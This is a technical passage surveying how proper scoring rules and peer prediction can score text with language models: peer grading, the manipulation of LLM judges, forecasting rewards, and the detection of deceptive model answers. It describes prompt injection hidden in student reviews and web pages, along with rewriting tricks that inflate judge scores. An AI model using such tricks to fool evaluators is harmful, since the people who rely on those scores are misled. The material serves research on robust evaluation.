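The buyer could change the evaluator once providers have learned its weaknesses, but only between tasks. The auction requires the evaluator to be public and fixed before bidding starts, so that the buyer cannot reject good work to avoid paying for it. This rule protects honest providers, but it also lets Z know in advance which evaluator its work must pass.

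## Scoring written reports with a language model as the reader

Provider Z made money from wrong answers because its pay depended on one overall verdict, and Z had learned which style earned a favourable one. A designer can instead use the language model only to identify what a text claims, then score those claims with a formula whose incentive guarantee has been proved. In *ElicitationGPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) built the original version of the system that Lu and colleagues later refined for peer grading, where students review each other's homework.

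### From a review to a score

Suppose the homework is a proof by induction. A language model first reads the instructor's reviews of all the submissions and lists the points they raise, such as whether the base case is correct. It then records whether each instructor review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The instructor's opinion counts as the truth about the submission, or its *state*, which is 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. The share of submissions with state 1 is the *prior* p, the best guess available to someone who has not opened the submission. The model then reads the student's review in the same way, and a proper scoring rule compares the student's position on each point with the instructor's. If the student doesn't mention a point, the rule treats the silence as a forecast of p.

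Lu and colleagues added a safeguard to the first step. Their model writes each remark's opposite next to it, then groups these pairs into 10 to 12 points. Without the pairing, "the base case is correct" and "the base case is wrong" could end up as separate points.

Several proper rules would fit into the last step. Wu and Hartline tested the *V-shaped rule*, which earlier work had derived as the rule that gives a reviewer the strongest reason to look at the work at all. For a prior of up to 1/2, it pays these scores on each point:

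| Student's position | Score if the state is 1 | Score if the state is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1 | 1/2 − p/(2(1 − p)) |
| Disagrees | 0 | 1/2 + p/(2(1 − p)) |
| Doesn't know or doesn't mention it | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For priors above 1/2, agreement and disagreement swap roles. Suppose 90% of submissions have a correct base case. A student who rightly says the base case is correct gets 0.56, and one who rightly says it is wrong gets 1. Silence always earns 0.5, and guessing earns the same on average. Writing "the base case is correct" without looking earns 0.56 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, while writing "the base case is wrong" earns 1 one time in ten and 0.44 otherwise.

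### Guarantees with a perfect reader and with a bad one

Wu and Hartline prove that the scheme is proper if the model reads every text correctly. The formula scores only the list of positions that the model extracts from a student's review. With correct reading, an honest review produces a list of the student's true beliefs, and under a proper rule no other list has a higher expected score. Any other review is also reduced to a list, so it can't have a higher expected score than the honest one.

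The proof depends on the model reading the instructor's reviews correctly. Lu and colleagues assume that it does, because instructors usually state their opinions clearly. If the model misreads the reviews, students do best by predicting the misreading, like the forecaster with the faulty rain gauge. The proof does not depend on a good list of points. The model draws up that list from the instructor's reviews alone, so the student cannot influence it, and a badly chosen point only makes the score less informative.

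A second theorem makes no assumption about the reader's accuracy. It states that a reviewer with no information about the submission cannot write anything with a higher expected score than "I don't know" would receive if read correctly.

The proof relies on the model reading the student's review without seeing what the instructor wrote about the submission. The positions it extracts, whether right or wrong, are therefore unrelated to the state, which the reviewer still believes is 1 with probability p. Under that belief, a proper rule gives no position a higher expected score than a forecast of p. If the model extracts different positions on different occasions, the overall expected score is an average of expected scores, none above that of a forecast of p.

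The theorem also covers some attempts to manipulate the model. A student might hide an instruction in the review telling the model to record agreement with the instructor on every point. The model can't follow this instruction because the instructor's review isn't in its input.

However, the proof requires that neither the writer nor the text contain information about the state. A student could paste the submission into the review without reading it. If the model then judges the base case itself, its answer depends on the state and the proof no longer applies. Lu and colleagues prompt the model to keep to the original meaning of each statement and avoid speculation, which should make this trick less effective.

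The theorem leaves open what reviewers who have read the work should do. If the model often misreads their comments, they might score higher by keeping quiet, but the gain from this or any other departure from honesty is limited. Given a reviewer's beliefs, no list of positions has a higher expected score than the honest one, so no text can beat an honest review that the model reads correctly. A dishonest reviewer can gain at most the expected score that an honest review loses to misreading. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the model misreads a position 5% of the time, the gain on that position is at most 0.05. The greedy solver in the VCG auction was similar, since its errors could only lower the total value below the optimum.

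### How often the reader can be wrong

Lu and colleagues make a stronger claim, which they credit to Wu and Hartline, that the scheme stays proper with any proper scoring rule as long as the model gets a reviewer's position wrong less than half the time. They give no proof. A short calculation supports the claim for the V-shaped rule but contradicts it for others.

Take a reviewer who knows the state of a point and can either report it or write "I don't know". For that state, let R be the score if the model reads the report correctly, W the score if the model reads the opposite, and N the score for "I don't know". Assume that the model always reads "I don't know" correctly. If it inverts the report with probability e, honesty earns (1 − e)R + eW on average. This is more than N only if

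e < (R − N)/(R − W).

Under the V-shaped rule, this threshold is 1/2 for both states, because a correct reading gains exactly as much over silence as an inverted one loses. A quadratic rule pays 1 minus the Brier penalty. Under this rule, a reviewer who knows that the state is 1 earns 1 if the model reads the report correctly and 0 if it inverts it. Silence counts as a forecast of the prior p and earns 1 − (1 − p)², so the threshold is (1 − p)². With a prior of 0.9, an honest report earns more than silence on average only if the model inverts fewer than 1% of such reports.

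The table compares the two rules for the base case that is correct in 90% of submissions.

| Rule | What the reviewer found | Correct reading | "I don't know" | Inverted reading | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-shaped | Correct base case | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 50% |
| V-shaped | Faulty base case | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Quadratic | Correct base case | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1% |
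| Quadratic | Faulty base case | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 81% |

Suppose the model inverts 5% of reports and the system uses the quadratic rule. A student who has checked the base case and found it correct expects a score of 0.95 for saying so and 0.99 for keeping quiet. A student who has found a mistake expects 0.95 for reporting it and only 0.19 for keeping quiet. So students would still report mistakes but would leave out confirmations of things that are usually right. They would still have a reason to check, since a student who checks and reports only mistakes averages about 0.99, against 0.91 for one who never checks. But the instructor could no longer tell whether a student who kept quiet had found the work correct or hadn't checked it.

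The logarithmic rule tolerates no inversions at all, because a confident report that the model reads backwards scores minus infinity.

No proper rule can improve on the V-shaped rule's threshold for both states at once. The proof measures every score relative to what a silent reviewer would receive in the same state. Let g₁ be the gain from a correct reading when the state is 1, and l₁ the loss from an inverted one. Define g₀ and l₀ in the same way for state 0. An uninformed reviewer who claims that the state is 1 gains g₁ with probability p and loses l₀ with probability 1 − p. A proper rule must not reward this claim on average, so pg₁ ≤ (1 − p)l₀. The same requirement for claiming that the state is 0 gives (1 − p)g₀ ≤ pl₁. Multiplying the two inequalities gives g₁g₀ ≤ l₁l₀. A threshold above 1/2 would require the gain to exceed the loss, which cannot happen in both states because g₁g₀ would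 then exceed l₁l₀.

The V-shaped rule also works better when reviewers are unsure. If the prior is 0.5 and a reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the base case is correct, the expected score for agreeing is 0.7 under either rule. The expected score for silence is 0.5 under the V-shaped rule but 0.75 under the quadratic rule, so the quadratic rule discourages this reviewer from sharing a useful opinion. Lu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a reviewer either knows the state or knows only the prior. They observed that the reviews in their data either took a definite position on a point or gave no information about it.

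The calculation assumed that the model recognizes silence, but it may not. Lu and colleagues prompt the model to avoid answering "Neither" whenever possible, which makes it more likely to find an opinion where the student expressed none. Under the V-shaped rule, this error doesn't change an uninformed student's expected score, because all three positions have an expected score of 1/2. Under the quadratic rule with a prior of 0.9, the student's expected score falls from 0.91 to 0.10 if the model reads silence as disagreement. The expected score falls by the same amount for a student who reports a real mistake that the instructor's review doesn't mention, because the system then scores the student as if the prior alone determined the state.

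### Matching the instructor's marks

A rule that rewards honesty can still produce scores that disagree with an instructor's marks. Lu and colleagues tested this on 516 student reviews of 148 submissions in two undergraduate algorithms classes, where the instructor had marked each review from 0 to 10. The V-shaped rule, averaged over all points, had a linear correlation of only 0.294 with these marks and a rank correlation of 0.301. A variant that scores each review only on the point where the student expects to do best had a rank correlation of 0.207. Wu and Hartline had also found that averaging agreed best with the instructor, though they ranked students by their average score over a whole class instead of ranking individual reviews.

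The averaged rule gives every point equal weight, but an instructor cares more about whether the algorithm works than about whether the submission is well structured. Lu and colleagues therefore designed an *aligned scoring rule*. Each point has six scores, one for each combination of the three positions a student can take and the two possible states. A computer chooses the scores that minimize the squared error between the total and the instructor's marks while keeping the rule proper. The problem is convex, so a standard search won't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

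The aligned rule's correlation with the instructor's marks was 0.717, and its rank correlation was 0.622. Its mean squared error was 1.73, compared with 3.74 for giving every review the same mark. A language model that marked the reviews directly, without being fitted to the instructor's marks, had a correlation of 0.554 with them. The aligned rule's advantage may be partly due to the fitting. With 10 to 12 points per assignment, the rule has 60 to 72 adjustable scores, while each assignment has only about 23 reviews on average. If the correlation was measured on the reviews used for fitting, it will probably be lower on new ones.

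The better match also makes the aligned rule less robust. The rule is proper with a perfect reader, but the fitting does not constrain its thresholds to stay at 1/2. On some points, such as whether the details of part A are clear, the fitted scores hardly depend on the student's position, so students have almost no incentive to report honestly on them.

A designer could keep every threshold at 1/2 by fitting only a weight for each point's V-shaped rule, plus a bonus that depends only on the state and so doesn't affect incentives. This would need three adjustable numbers per point instead of six. Lu and colleagues did not test such a rule, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from giving important points more weight and how much from abandoning the V shape. The designer could instead measure how often the reader inverts a report and require every threshold to exceed that rate.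 This adds only linear constraints, so the problem stays convex.

### Letting the model give the mark

Wu and Hartline tested a simpler method, in which the model sees both reviews and is asked for a mark, and found that fabricated comments could raise a review's expected score. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of tests on four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model scored a text by comparing it with a reference text. On the peer-grading data that Wu and Hartline had used, the scores had rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.54 with human ratings. BLEU and ROUGE-L, two older measures that count shared words, had negative correlations on the same data.

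Xu and colleagues then altered the reviews in six ways that added no information about the homework. They rewrote them in another style, appended the same empty sentences to each, or made the opinions more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme. Depending on the model, four to six of these changes significantly raised the score. The manipulations succeeded in 18 to 26 of 30 tests across all the datasets, which also included summaries and answers to questions. The effect could be small, as when rewriting reviews of machine-learning papers raised their scores by 0.25 standard deviations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.17 with GPT-5-mini. But rewriting with a language model costs almost nothing, and a student could combine several of these changes.

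They also tested what happens when a writer knows little about the work. A model rewrote reviews of machine-learning papers from the abstract alone, and none of the four judges scored these versions significantly lower than the originals. When a model wrote new answers to medical questions from the question alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini scored them more than a standard deviation higher than the originals. Some of that increase may be deserved, since a language model may know the answer to a medical question without consulting any evidence, but the scores for the paper reviews are harder to justify in this way.

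Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as a judge but much harder to manipulate when given a narrower task. Xu and colleagues designed a scoring method in which the model takes one statement at a time from the reference and decides whether the candidate text supports it. The model does the same for statements from an unrelated reference, and the score rises with support for the first set and falls with support for the second. Generic remarks tend to support both sets equally, so they add little to the score. None of the 30 manipulation tests significantly raised this score, and removing information significantly lowered it in 34 of 37 tests. But its rank correlation with human ratings on the peer-grading data was only 0.20, well below that of the direct judges.

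Xu and colleagues prove a version of the 2δ bound for methods of this kind, but they note that the error must stay small on manipulated texts as well as ordinary ones. They chose all the manipulations in advance, so the tests don't show how the method would fare against someone who kept searching for a weakness. They also left ElicitationGPT and the aligned rule out of the comparison.

### Proper rules as training rewards

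Under a proper scoring rule, participants get the highest expected score by reporting honestly, but they still have to discover this. A student can work it out by reasoning, whereas a language model in training adjusts its behaviour in small steps according to the rewards it receives. Two rules with the same best report can therefore change the model's behaviour in different ways during training.

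In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events in five runs, each using a different strictly proper rule as the reward. The model received news from before a cut-off date and gave the probability of a later event, such as a candidate winning an election. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. A separate system determined the outcomes from later news without seeing the forecasts. Its mistakes would train the model to predict the recorded outcome rather than the true one, as the rain gauge's mistakes would.

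During training, the model made eight forecasts for each question. The training method reinforced those that scored above the group's average and discouraged the rest, in proportion to the difference. The scoring rule therefore determined which improvements counted most. If the event happens, the Brier rule scores a forecast of 0.10 better than one of 0.02 by 0.15 points, and a forecast of 0.9 better than one of 0.5 by 0.24. Under the logarithmic rule, the first difference is 1.61 and the second is 0.59. The logarithmic rule puts far more pressure on the model to avoid confident mistakes.

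The other three rewards were the spherical rule and two members of the beta family: Beta(2,8), which gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8), which gives more weight to errors near 0.5. In the table of test results, a lower Brier score is better, and calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Length is in tokens, the word fragments a model produces.

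| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

Of the test events, 28.5% happened, so forecasting 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. All five rewards improved on the original model, but Beta(8,8) barely improved its calibration. About 97% of that rule's weight lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so it gives forecasts of 0.05 and 0.15 nearly the same score. Most of the events did not happen, so many of the forecasts that needed correcting were probably in the range where the rule has little weight.

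The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score by only 0.0005. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic training three times each, the logarithmic reward did better, with an average score of 0.1651 compared with 0.1662 for the Brier reward. The scores of the three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. All runs also used the same training settings, which may have suited some rules better than others.

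The models differed more consistently in the kinds of error they made. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split forecasting errors into bias, random noise and failure to use relevant information. Across the repeated runs, Brier-trained models used information better, while log-trained models had less bias and less noise. Averaging several forecasts removes much of the noise but none of the bias, so the Brier-trained models' extra noise matters less to someone who can combine many forecasts than to someone who must act on one.

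## Scoring answers against each other when no correct answer is known

Brier scored forecasters against the weather, and ElicitationGPT scores students against their instructor, but often no such reference is available. A restaurant review has no answer key, and someone evaluating a very capable language model may be unable to tell whether its answers are right. *Peer prediction* instead pays each participant for how much their answer helps to predict what another participant said about the same question. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005 for simple reports such as "good" or "bad". Their scheme requires knowing how one person's report relates to another's, which language models now make it possible to estimate for ordinary text.

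### Paying for predictions

Call the participant being paid the source and the other one the target. An expert states the probability of the target's answer t twice, before and after seeing the source's answer s. If these probabilities are q(t) and q(t | s), the source receives

log q(t | s) − log q(t).

With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and an answer that doubles the probability of the target's response scores 1 bit.

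Suppose two inspectors visit the same kitchen separately and each report it as clean or dirty. The two answers are equally likely, and the inspectors' honest reports agree 80% of the time. One inspector, the source, is scored on how much their report helps an expert predict the report of the other, the target. When the source reports "clean", a correct expert raises the probability that the target said "clean" from 50% to 80%. The source gains 0.68 bits if the target agrees and loses 1.32 bits otherwise, so honest reporting gains 0.278 bits on average. Reporting the opposite of what they saw would lose the source 0.92 bits on average, and guessing without a visit would lose 0.32. Submitting a blank form would score 0 because it gives the expert no information.

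In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) prove a version of the classical theorem for any number of participants and experts. If everyone holds the same correct beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to deviate. This follows because the logarithmic rule is proper and an honest answer leads the expert to the true forecast. Everyone's payoff in this equilibrium is also at least as high as in any other. The guarantee is weaker than the one for the second-price auction because the source's best answer depends on the target being honest, whereas Anna's best bid didn't depend on her rivals' behaviour.

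### When the expert's probabilities are wrong

Now let the expert be a language model whose probabilities q differ from the correct ones, p. For any pair of answers, the score equals

[log p(t | s) − log p(t)] − log [p(t | s)/q(t | s)] + log [p(t)/q(t)].

Averaging over the answers that honest participants give turns this into

I(S; T) − average KL(p(t | s) ‖ q(t | s)) + KL(p(t) ‖ q(t)).

The first term is the *mutual information* between the two answers, which is the expected score when the expert's forecasts are correct. The *KL divergence*, KL(p ‖ q), is the expected log score that a forecaster loses by announcing q when the truth is p. It is zero if q is correct and positive otherwise, so errors in the forecast the expert makes after seeing the source's answer lower the score. Errors in the prior, the forecast made before seeing that answer, raise the score because they make the answer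 look more helpful than it was. But the prior term is the same whatever the source writes, so it doesn't change any single participant's incentives.

Suppose the expert in the kitchen example assumes that inspectors agree 99% of the time. An honest source now gains 0.99 bits when the target agrees but loses 5.64 when the target disagrees. The average is 0.278 − 0.618 = −0.34 bits, so the source would do better with a blank form. An honest report and a blank form score the same when the assumed rate is about 96%. Underestimating agreement does less harm. If the expert assumes 60%, an honest source still averages 0.15 bits, and honest reports score higher than blank forms at any assumed rate between 50% and 96%.

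The formula also limits the gain from lying. No lie can carry more information about the target's answer than the truth does, and the expert's errors on a lie can only lower the lie's score. So a lie gains at most the expert's average error on honest answers, which is 0.618 bits here. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves such a bound for written reviews. If the model's KL error is at most ε after any honest review, no deviation raises the expected score by more than ε.

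The bound in money depends on how much effort the payment has to cover. Suppose a visit costs the inspector £5 in effort. With a correct expert, a rate of £18 per bit covers this. If the expert's error could be as large as 0.1 bits, the designer has to pay £28 per bit to be sure that the inspector is better off visiting and reporting honestly than submitting a blank form. At that rate, an inspector who has visited might gain up to £2.80 by misreporting.

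### Reviews scored by other reviews

An error of 0.1 is hard to achieve for whole texts because the errors on each token add up. An average error of 0.05 per token comes to 15 over a 300-token review, which can be much larger than the information that two reviews share.

Lu and colleagues tested their 2024 method on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020, before reviewers commonly used language models. GPT-4 first rewrote each review in a standard form, so that reviewers would not earn points for having similar writing styles. Llama 2, an open-weight model, then calculated how probable one review was given another. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the expected score by 2.9 on the log scale, and replacing it with one by the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered it by 10.0.

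Individual comparisons varied widely around these averages. The fall of 2.9 had a standard deviation of 20.5, and the changes roughly followed a bell curve, so the GPT-4 review would have scored higher in about 44% of comparisons. An expected difference is enough to create an incentive, but being 95% sure of ranking the human reviews first would require averaging over about 135 comparisons.

A second version of the method also shows the model the paper's abstract, both before and after it sees the source's review, so a reviewer who only paraphrases the abstract adds nothing to the prediction. In this version, the fall for GPT-4 reviews was 5.4, with a standard deviation of 14.7, and about 20 comparisons would be enough. The theoretical bound is probably uninformative for either version, because it allows for the worst error on any honest review. The experiments suggest that much of the model's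 error is common to good and bad reviews and cancels out in a comparison.

### Experts with different beliefs

The classical theorem requires everyone to share the same beliefs. Qiu and colleagues relax this by supposing that each participant's and each expert's beliefs are an independent draw from one population. Their scheme averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. They prove that honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody gains more than ε by deviating, provided that the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

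(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here I₀ limits how strongly anyone believes two answers to be associated, L₀ limits how far two people can disagree about an answer's probability, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Setting I₀ = L₀ = 1 allows the relevant probabilities to differ by a factor of about 2.7. For a question with four options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then gives about 1,500 participants and as many experts. The true requirement may be higher, because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires samples that grow with 1/ε². Replacing 1/ε with 1/ε² in the formula raises the figure to about 18,000. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the larger number of possible answers alone raises the result of even the original formula to 1.6 million.

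The experiments used a handful of participants and often a single expert, so they are far outside the theorem's range. The theorem's assumption about the population matters more than the number of participants or experts, though. Averaging over many experts removes errors that differ between experts, but not an error they all share, such as assuming 99% agreement in the kitchen example. A tiny language model is also unlikely to come from the same population as the large models it is scoring.

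### Small experts and large participants

Qiu and colleagues nevertheless got good results from a tiny expert. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They tried to undo the damage without using correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subject areas, and an expert with 135 million parameters scored the answers against each other. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones restored most of the lost accuracy. Pairs chosen by a model judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

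The researchers interpret this as evidence that the method withstands optimization pressure. But they fixed the pairs before training began, so the model never learned how the expert would score its new answers and could not search for the expert's weaknesses.

They also measured how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones, using experts of 0.135 to 7 billion parameters and participants of 2 to 27 billion. The scores distinguished them better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The deceptive participants were instructed to give false but extremely convincing answers, and a judge that cannot check an answer may well rate the convincing one higher.

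This seems to conflict with the calculation above, since a smaller expert should make larger errors. But the mutual information also depends on the expert, because the source is rewarded only for what its answer adds to what the expert could work out from the question. If an expert can already predict which of two answers the target gave with 95% confidence, at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, compared with 1 bit if it can only guess. A stronger expert therefore makes smaller errors, but the source's answer also adds less information, so the expert can reward honesty less reliably. Qiu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, comparing the expert to a juror who needs an informant's testimony only when the case is too hard to solve alone. They did not measure the errors and the mutual information separately, so the explanation remains untested.

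Size alone does not explain the results either. When the participants were honest and deceptive versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest version scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert from the same family, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter model.

Another test measured how well the scores predicted whether an answer was correct. The participants had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so comparing the columns is more informative than reading the absolute values.

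| Parameters of expert or judge | Correlation, peer prediction | Correlation, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. If a judge about as capable as the participants is available, it is better to have it grade the answers directly than to score them against each other.

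### Scores that ignore the expert's confidence

The 99% expert did so much damage because the logarithmic score is unbounded. In a bounded alternative, the expert judges only whether two answers are more alike than chance would make them. The source gains ½ for a yes and loses ½ for a no, and the designer subtracts the same score computed with an answer to an unrelated question. In the kitchen example, an honest source earns 0.3 on average whether the expert assumes 60% agreement or 99%, because the expert only has to be right that inspectors agree more often than not.

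The two kinds of score also performed differently in practice. Xu, Schoenebeck and Lu (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, found that a logarithmic score was harder to inflate by rephrasing or padding than marks given by a GPT-4o judge. In the 2026 manipulation tests described in the previous section, Xu and colleagues inflated that logarithmic score in 7 of 30 cases. They never inflated a bounded score that compared whole texts, but it failed to fall significantly in 15 of 37 tests that removed information, compared with 5 for the logarithmic score.

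*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses a bounded score to decide which websites a search engine should summarize. For each web page, a language model drafts a summary from the other pages and splits it into separate claims, so the page cannot influence the claims it is scored on. The model then records whether each page supports each claim, contradicts it or takes no position. A page's score is how often it agrees with another page about the same claim, minus how often its position on one claim matches the other page's position on a different claim. A page that supports everything gets zero on average, because it matches other pages equally often whether the claims are the same or different.

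Suppose half the claims are true and every page takes a position on each claim and is right 80% of the time. Two pages agree on 68% of claims and would match by chance on 50%, so each scores the difference, 0.18. If the model randomly inverts 10% of one page's positions, that page's score falls to 0.144. Honest positions still earn the page its highest score, but the formal guarantee assumes that the model reads positions correctly.

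The search engine rewards a page by including it in the summary if its score passes a threshold. With few claims, a careless page may pass by luck and an honest one may fail, so the guarantee becomes exact only as the number of claims grows. Jiang and colleagues also give a bound for finite numbers and say a moderately large number of claims is enough. In the example, however, their bound requires about 2,050 claims, far more than a search summary contains, to ensure that a page reversing half its positions gains no more than 5% of the value of being included. Their alternative is to include each page with a probability that rises linearly with its score. Honesty is then strictly best even with few claims, but some unreliable pages get in.

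The method worked well in tests where accurate pages outnumbered false ones. Each question came with five accurate pages, one of them very terse, and two false pages, one of which contained hidden instructions to the summarizer. On 1,100 questions that people had typed into Google, 72% of the method's summaries gave the right answer, compared with 25% of ordinary summaries and 39% of summaries restricted to claims that most pages supported.

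### Payments that need no expert

A scheme can also reward a model for judging other models' answers. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model answers questions and several others label each answer right or wrong. For every pair of labellers, the scheme counts how often both said "right", how often both said "wrong", how often only the first said "right", and how often only the second did. It multiplies the two agreement counts, subtracts the product of the two disagreement counts, and repeats this on a second batch of questions. The reward is the product of the two results.

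Suppose in each batch of ten the two labellers agree on "right" four times, agree on "wrong" four times, and disagree once in each direction. Each batch gives 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15, and the payment is 15 × 15 = 225. A labeller that always answers "right" gets zero. No expert has to estimate probabilities, and by the theorem, honest labelling maximizes the expected payment whatever strategies the others use.

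However, a labeller that inverts every label gets the same score, because each batch then gives −15 and the product is still 225. The proof therefore shows that honesty is best only up to a relabelling of the answers. Chen and colleagues keep the models close to an initial policy that they assume is truthful, which should prevent the models from inverting every label.

After ten rounds of adjustment, the majority label from three labellers of about 7 billion parameters each was correct on 87.0% of the school science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the figures were 70.7% and 60.0%. On GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, the majority label was correct 22.5% of the time, which was better than the alternatives but below the 25% expected from random guessing. None of the alternatives rewarded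 the same three models for plain agreement, so the improvement may come from the models' repeated adjustment to one another rather than from this particular reward rule.

### Agreeing without saying anything

*On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) explains that if a scheme rewards participants only for matching each other, they do best by always giving the same answer. The standard remedy is to reward answers that are more common among peers than expected beforehand. The logarithmic score does this by subtracting log q(t), where q(t) is the probability given to the target's answer t beforehand. If every inspector always writes "clean", an expert who knows this is certain of the target's answer from the start, so the score is zero.

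A language model acting as the expert may not know the prior probability of an answer. Suppose all the participants answer with the same odd phrase, and the expert gives that phrase a probability of one in a thousand beforehand and 50% after seeing the source use it. Each participant earns about 9 bits for conveying no information, entirely because of the expert's error on the prior. Participants can change that error term only by acting as a group.

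Qiu and colleagues partly guard against this by showing the expert three of the target's past answers before it makes either prediction, so a phrase repeated in every answer would no longer be surprising. A group could still vary the phrase from question to question. They also tested coordinated dishonesty among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and results varied when three participants were deceptive. Even then, a participant that switched to honesty on its own generally raised its score.

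Jiang and colleagues added four pages that contradicted every claim, and so carried no information about which claims were true. A majority-based score ranked these pages highly, while Jiang and colleagues' score put them near zero. If most pages instead agreed to support the false claims and contradict the true ones, they would match each other more often than chance and get positive scores, and honest pages would get negative ones. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the average page is informative.

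### Sharing the same mistakes

Chen and colleagues assume that their labellers' errors are independent given the truth, on the grounds that the models run separately. But models trained on much the same text can share a misconception, which is also a problem for panels of model judges. Goel gives the example of a model answering that Adam and Eve ate an apple, although the Bible doesn't name the fruit. Two models with this misconception can both report it honestly and score well for agreeing, so the incentive can work as the theorem guarantees even though the answer is wrong.

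An expert that already predicts the misconception gives little reward for it. If it gives "apple" a probability of 90%, raising this to 99% adds only 0.14 bits to the source's score. If it started at 50%, raising this to 99% would add 0.99 bits. A small expert may have the advantage of leaving more for participants to explain, but it is also less likely to predict a popular error.

Participants can also share a shortcut. Suppose inspectors could judge a kitchen by the age of the building without going inside, and would then agree 95% of the time. A correct expert would give each of them a score of 0.71 bits instead of 0.278, for less work. If age has nothing to do with cleanliness, no inspector gains by switching alone, but they would all score higher if they switched together. The theorem that honest reporting scores at least as high as any other equilibrium doesn't cover this case, because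 it considers only reports based on what a participant honestly concluded. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that found such an equilibrium in peer grading, and they use the abstract as a remedy. An expert who knows the building's age in advance gives no reward for reports based on it, but the designer has to identify the shortcut first.

To check that their scores did not merely reward similarity, Qiu and colleagues ran a test with an honest and a deceptive model from each of three families, and smaller experts again did better. That makes shared style an unlikely explanation, but the deceptive models had been instructed to lie, so the test doesn't cover mistakes that all three families make without being told to lie. Results by subject suggest that such mistakes might matter in the humanities and general knowledge. Across models and topics, the correlation between average scores and accuracy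 was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

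## Interactive proofs with a paid prover or a trained verifier

Peer prediction can pay as much for a shared mistake as for the truth, because it compares participants' answers only with each other. When a question has a definite mathematical answer, the verifier can sometimes base the payment on a fact instead, by checking one small part of a problem it couldn't solve in full. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) shows how to do this with a proper scoring rule. It assumes a prover that has unlimited computing power and acts only to maximize its payment.

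### Paying for a count

Azar and Micali's protocol pays a prover to count the assignments that make a logical formula true. An assignment sets each of the formula's n variables to true or false, so there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. Testing one is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to count the satisfying assignments for every formula. The prover announces a count y. The verifier then tests one random assignment and pays the prover by the Brier score, treating y/2ⁿ as a forecast of the chance that the assignment makes the formula true.

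That chance is exactly the true count divided by 2ⁿ, so the prover gets the highest expected payment by reporting the right count. The verifier never finds out whether the count was right. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, one message from a paid prover can settle questions that one message from an unpaid prover can't. If the prover and verifier can exchange many messages, paid and unpaid proofs cover the same problems.

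A count that is off by k raises the expected penalty by (k/2ⁿ)², so an error of one costs the prover only 4⁻ⁿ. (Azar and Micali's payments are twice as large, which doubles this loss.) Suppose the formula has 20 variables, giving about a million assignments, and the maximum payment is £1 million. Miscounting by one costs the prover less than a ten-thousandth of a penny. If miscounting by one saved the prover £1 of computing, the maximum payment would have to exceed £1 trillion to make the exact count worthwhile.

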